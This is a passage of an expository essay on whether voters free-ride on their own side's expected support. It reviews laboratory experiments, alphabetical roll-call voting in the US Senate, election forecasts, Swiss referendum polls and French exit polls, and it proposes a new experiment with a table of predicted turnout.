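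Großer and Schram (2008), in *Public Opinion Polls, Voter Turnout, and Welfare*, studied the effect of telling people how much support each side had. They divided 288 students into electorates of 12, with three to nine supporters on each side. In some electorates a perfectly accurate poll revealed the split before each vote, and in others nobody knew it. Polls increased turnout overall, especially when they showed an even split. Majorities generally benefited from the polls, which should often have hurt them if news of a large lead had made them complacent.

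In a more recent experiment, *Jumping on the Bandwagon and off the Titanic*, Hizen, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) studied elections in which voters belonged to groups and the groups' results were combined to choose a winner, much as American states choose a president. Turnout was higher than the theory predicted on the majority side and lower on the minority side. Kuo and Wang found the opposite, that underdogs are especially keen to vote, so the laboratory evidence does not support a single rule about which side is keener.

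### Winning, duty and mistakes

One explanation for high turnout among a favourite's supporters is that people enjoy having voted for the winner. Suppose this pleasure is worth 1.5 to the club member and her evening is worth only 1. If A has five reliable votes, she is certain to get the pleasure by voting, so she goes to the meeting even though her vote can't change the result. The safer A's lead, the surer she is of the pleasure. A taste for backing winners therefore counteracts free riding and can hide it completely, because the observed turnout shows only which effect is stronger.

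A sense of duty would raise turnout on both sides, and there is no obvious reason it would grow with the size of a lead. It also probably doesn't explain the extra votes in most laboratory elections. Herrera and colleagues never mentioned voting, winning or losing in their instructions. They asked students to choose between X, which counted as voting, and Y, which paid a bonus. Students who chose X too often were probably not thinking about civic duty. Real voters may be, which is a reason to expect less free riding outside the laboratory.

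Mistakes explain a different part of the pattern. Levine and Palfrey used quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people choose the better option more often than the worse one, but not always, and expect others to make mistakes too. If people chose at random, half of them would vote, so mistakes pull turnout towards 50 percent. In a large election where voting is the better option for almost nobody, nearly every mistake is an extra vote. Herrera and colleagues found the same pull. On the straight line that best fits their results, actual turnout is 34 percent when predicted turnout is 30 percent, and 67 percent when predicted turnout is 70 percent.

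Such mistakes can make the free-rider effect look weaker than it is, because they shrink the difference in turnout between a safe lead and a close race. They can't easily explain why turnout would keep rising as a lead grows, which requires that people either enjoy winning or misunderstand when their votes matter.

Experience might correct a misunderstanding. In *Voter Turnout as a Participation Game*, Schram and Sonnemans (1996) ran repeated winner-take-all elections with 12, 14 or 28 voters. Turnout fell from around 50 percent to around 20 percent. This suggests that people can learn to stay home, but the size of a participant's own side made little difference, so the decline doesn't show that they learned to rely on their allies.

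### Learning to let others vote

The group experiment in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* followed people for longer and recorded how much they earned by abstaining. Of its 76 groups of five, 18 were a comparison that never voted. The other 58 played 25 rounds. In each round, members contributed to a common pot, the experimenters doubled it, and the group voted on how to divide it. Members could vote to reward those who had contributed at least the average, to reward those who had contributed no more than the average, or to divide the pot equally.

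Abstention rose with the cost of voting, and abstainers clearly did better than voters in the same group and round only when voting cost 3 units. At that cost, abstainers received 1.16 units less from the pot than voters did, but they saved the 3 units that each voter paid, which left them 1.84 units ahead.

Within a given group, participants earned more by abstaining than by voting, even though voters did better when compared across groups. At a cost of 3, participants who usually voted to reward high contributors received an average of 11.54 units per round from the pot after paying to vote, while habitual abstainers received 7.77. But a person can't move to a more cooperative group by voting, so she can only compare voting with abstaining in her own group. Participants seem to have noticed that abstaining earned them more, since abstainers who had done relatively well were more likely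 to abstain again.

This is good evidence that people will let others bear the cost of voting when they can see that they gain by it. But the experiment differed from the situation in the club. Members were dividing a common pot and nobody belonged to a fixed side. A person who abstained might have been relying on others, giving up, or saving money without thinking about the result. The groups also had no uninformed voters who were sure to back one option, so the experiment didn't test whether people rely on such voters.

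### Senators who vote in alphabetical order

The closest match outside the laboratory to free riding on one's own side comes from the United States Senate, where the clerk calls names in alphabetical order. Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby (2018) found in *Backward Induction in the Wild?* that senators early in the alphabet are less likely than those near the end to vote with the majority of their own party.

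To see why the order might matter, suppose that senators vote alphabetically and a party needs two more votes to pass a bill, with three of its senators left to vote. Each gains 10 if the bill passes but loses 1 by voting for it, because that annoys people at home. If the first senator votes against the bill, the other two will both vote for it, because each would rather lose 1 than miss out on 10. The first senator can foresee this, so she votes against the bill, pleases her constituents and still gets the law she wanted. The last senator can't rely on anyone voting after her.

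Alphabetical order is useful because a senator's surname has little to do with how much she wants a bill. Spenkuch and colleagues also considered whether later senators were learning from earlier votes, or whether party leaders were buying votes, and concluded that neither explained the pattern. Their study comes close to isolating free riding, but the senators are choosing how to vote rather than whether to turn up, and the colleagues they rely on are well informed. Those colleagues also have a choice, unlike the five in the club.

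### Forecasts, polls and results already known

The free-rider effect is harder to detect in large elections. In a very large electorate, the only people who vote may be those with little or no net cost of voting. Herrera and colleagues point out that people who are happy to vote anyway don't free-ride, so the two sides can turn out at the same rate. The absence of an underdog effect in a national election is therefore weak evidence against the theory.

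A forecast can make a race look more decided than a poll does. If a candidate's expected share of the vote is 52 percent, with a standard error of 2 points, her chance of winning is about 84 percent, which some readers will mistake for a landslide. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, found in experiments that such forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced voting. They argue that forecasts mainly hurt the candidate who is ahead, and they raise the possibility that this happened to Hillary Clinton in 2016. In survey data from that year, people who expected a decisive result were less likely to report having voted.

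That fits the free-rider effect but doesn't isolate it. The survey result is a correlation, and people who follow politics closely may be more likely to vote and less sure who will win. A forecast also changes two beliefs at once, since a Democrat who sees that Clinton has an 84 percent chance of winning may conclude that other Democrats will supply the votes or that no single vote will count. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to show the same forecast to supporters of both candidates and find that turnout falls more among Clinton's.

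Swiss referendums provide better evidence about timing. *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2024) compares daily counts of postal votes in Geneva with the release dates of national polls. Turnout rose sharply just after a poll showed a close race. The effect was larger where newspapers covered the polls more, which suggests that people were responding to the news itself.

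These results show that beliefs about closeness can affect turnout, although revising those beliefs had no detectable effect in the American field experiments described earlier. The results fit less well with free riding. If a wide lead had been keeping the favourite's supporters at home, a closer poll should have brought them back and increased the favourite's share. Bursztyn and colleagues found that closer polls increased the underdog's share instead. That would happen if the underdog's discouraged supporters regained hope, or if voters changed their minds.

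The most extreme case is an election whose result people already know. In some French overseas territories, people voted after mainland exit polls had revealed the winner, until a reform moved their vote to the previous day. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimates that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Supporters of the winner could safely stay home, but supporters of the loser had just as little reason to vote. Those who did vote were more likely to back the winner. Some may have switched sides, so the published vote shares don't show which side lost more voters, but they give no evidence that the winner's supporters were the ones staying home.

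Small local elections should suit the theory better. *The Performance of Pivotal-Voter Models in Small-Scale Elections* (Coate, Conlin and Moro, 2008) fitted a pivotal-voter model to Texas referendums on the sale of alcohol. The model matched overall turnout fairly well but predicted closer results than actually occurred. In such a model, the larger side's free riding and the smaller side's extra effort narrow the margin. The wider margins in Texas suggest that one or both effects were weaker than the model predicts.

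The shareholder estimates discussed earlier remain the strongest field evidence for the free-rider effect, but they rely on a model to infer what the absent shareholders wanted. They therefore can't identify a supporter who stayed home because they expected A to win without their vote.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the number of uninformed votes that a supporter can count on. The experiment with two jars came close by adding 0, 6 or 12 certain votes for one side, but voting was free, and the question was how uninformed students would respond. Großer and Schram included "allied" voters, who kept the same preference in every round. These voters could still abstain, and each side had three, so they gave neither side a lead.

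A direct test could put each participant in the place of the supporter with four uncertain opponents, whose votes a computer would simulate. A win is again worth 10. Before deciding whether to vote, the participant learns how many uninformed people have come to vote for A and draws a voting cost, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. With these numbers, predicted turnout equals the chance of being pivotal. The table also shows the prediction if each uninformed voter has a one-in-ten chance of voting for B instead, and if the participant gets pleasure worth 1 from having voted for the winner.

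| Uninformed votes expected for A | All certain | Each backs A with probability 0.9 | All certain, and she enjoys backing the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% | 35% |
| 1 | 63% | 57% | 73% |
| 2 | 63% | 56% | 79% |
| 3 | 31% | 38% | 51% |
| 4 | 6% | 24% | 26% |
| 5 | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| 6 | 0% | 9% | 20% |

The differences are much larger than the four-point gap in the nine-voter elections. Going from three certain votes to four should lower turnout by 25 points, and with 100 participants in each row, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points. The upper rows also matter because a sense of duty worth 1 would raise turnout by 20 points in every row of the first column, whereas enjoyment of backing the winner would add little while A is likely to lose.

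The experimenters would also need to test whether participants stay home partly because the other voters are uninformed or only because those voters' support for A is certain. In half of the sessions, the votes for A could come from people who had studied both options and had to vote. If participants stayed home just as often in those sessions, they would be relying only on the certain votes. If they stayed home less often when the voters were uninformed, they would presumably be worried that somebody might explain the proposals to those voters before the vote.

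A second stage could replace the simulated opponents with real ones and give A several informed supporters. Each supporter would then have to guess whether the others were also relying on the uninformed votes, and the opponents might turn out because they expected the supporters to do so. Running the simple version first would show whether people respond to guaranteed votes at all, before anyone studies what they believe about one another.
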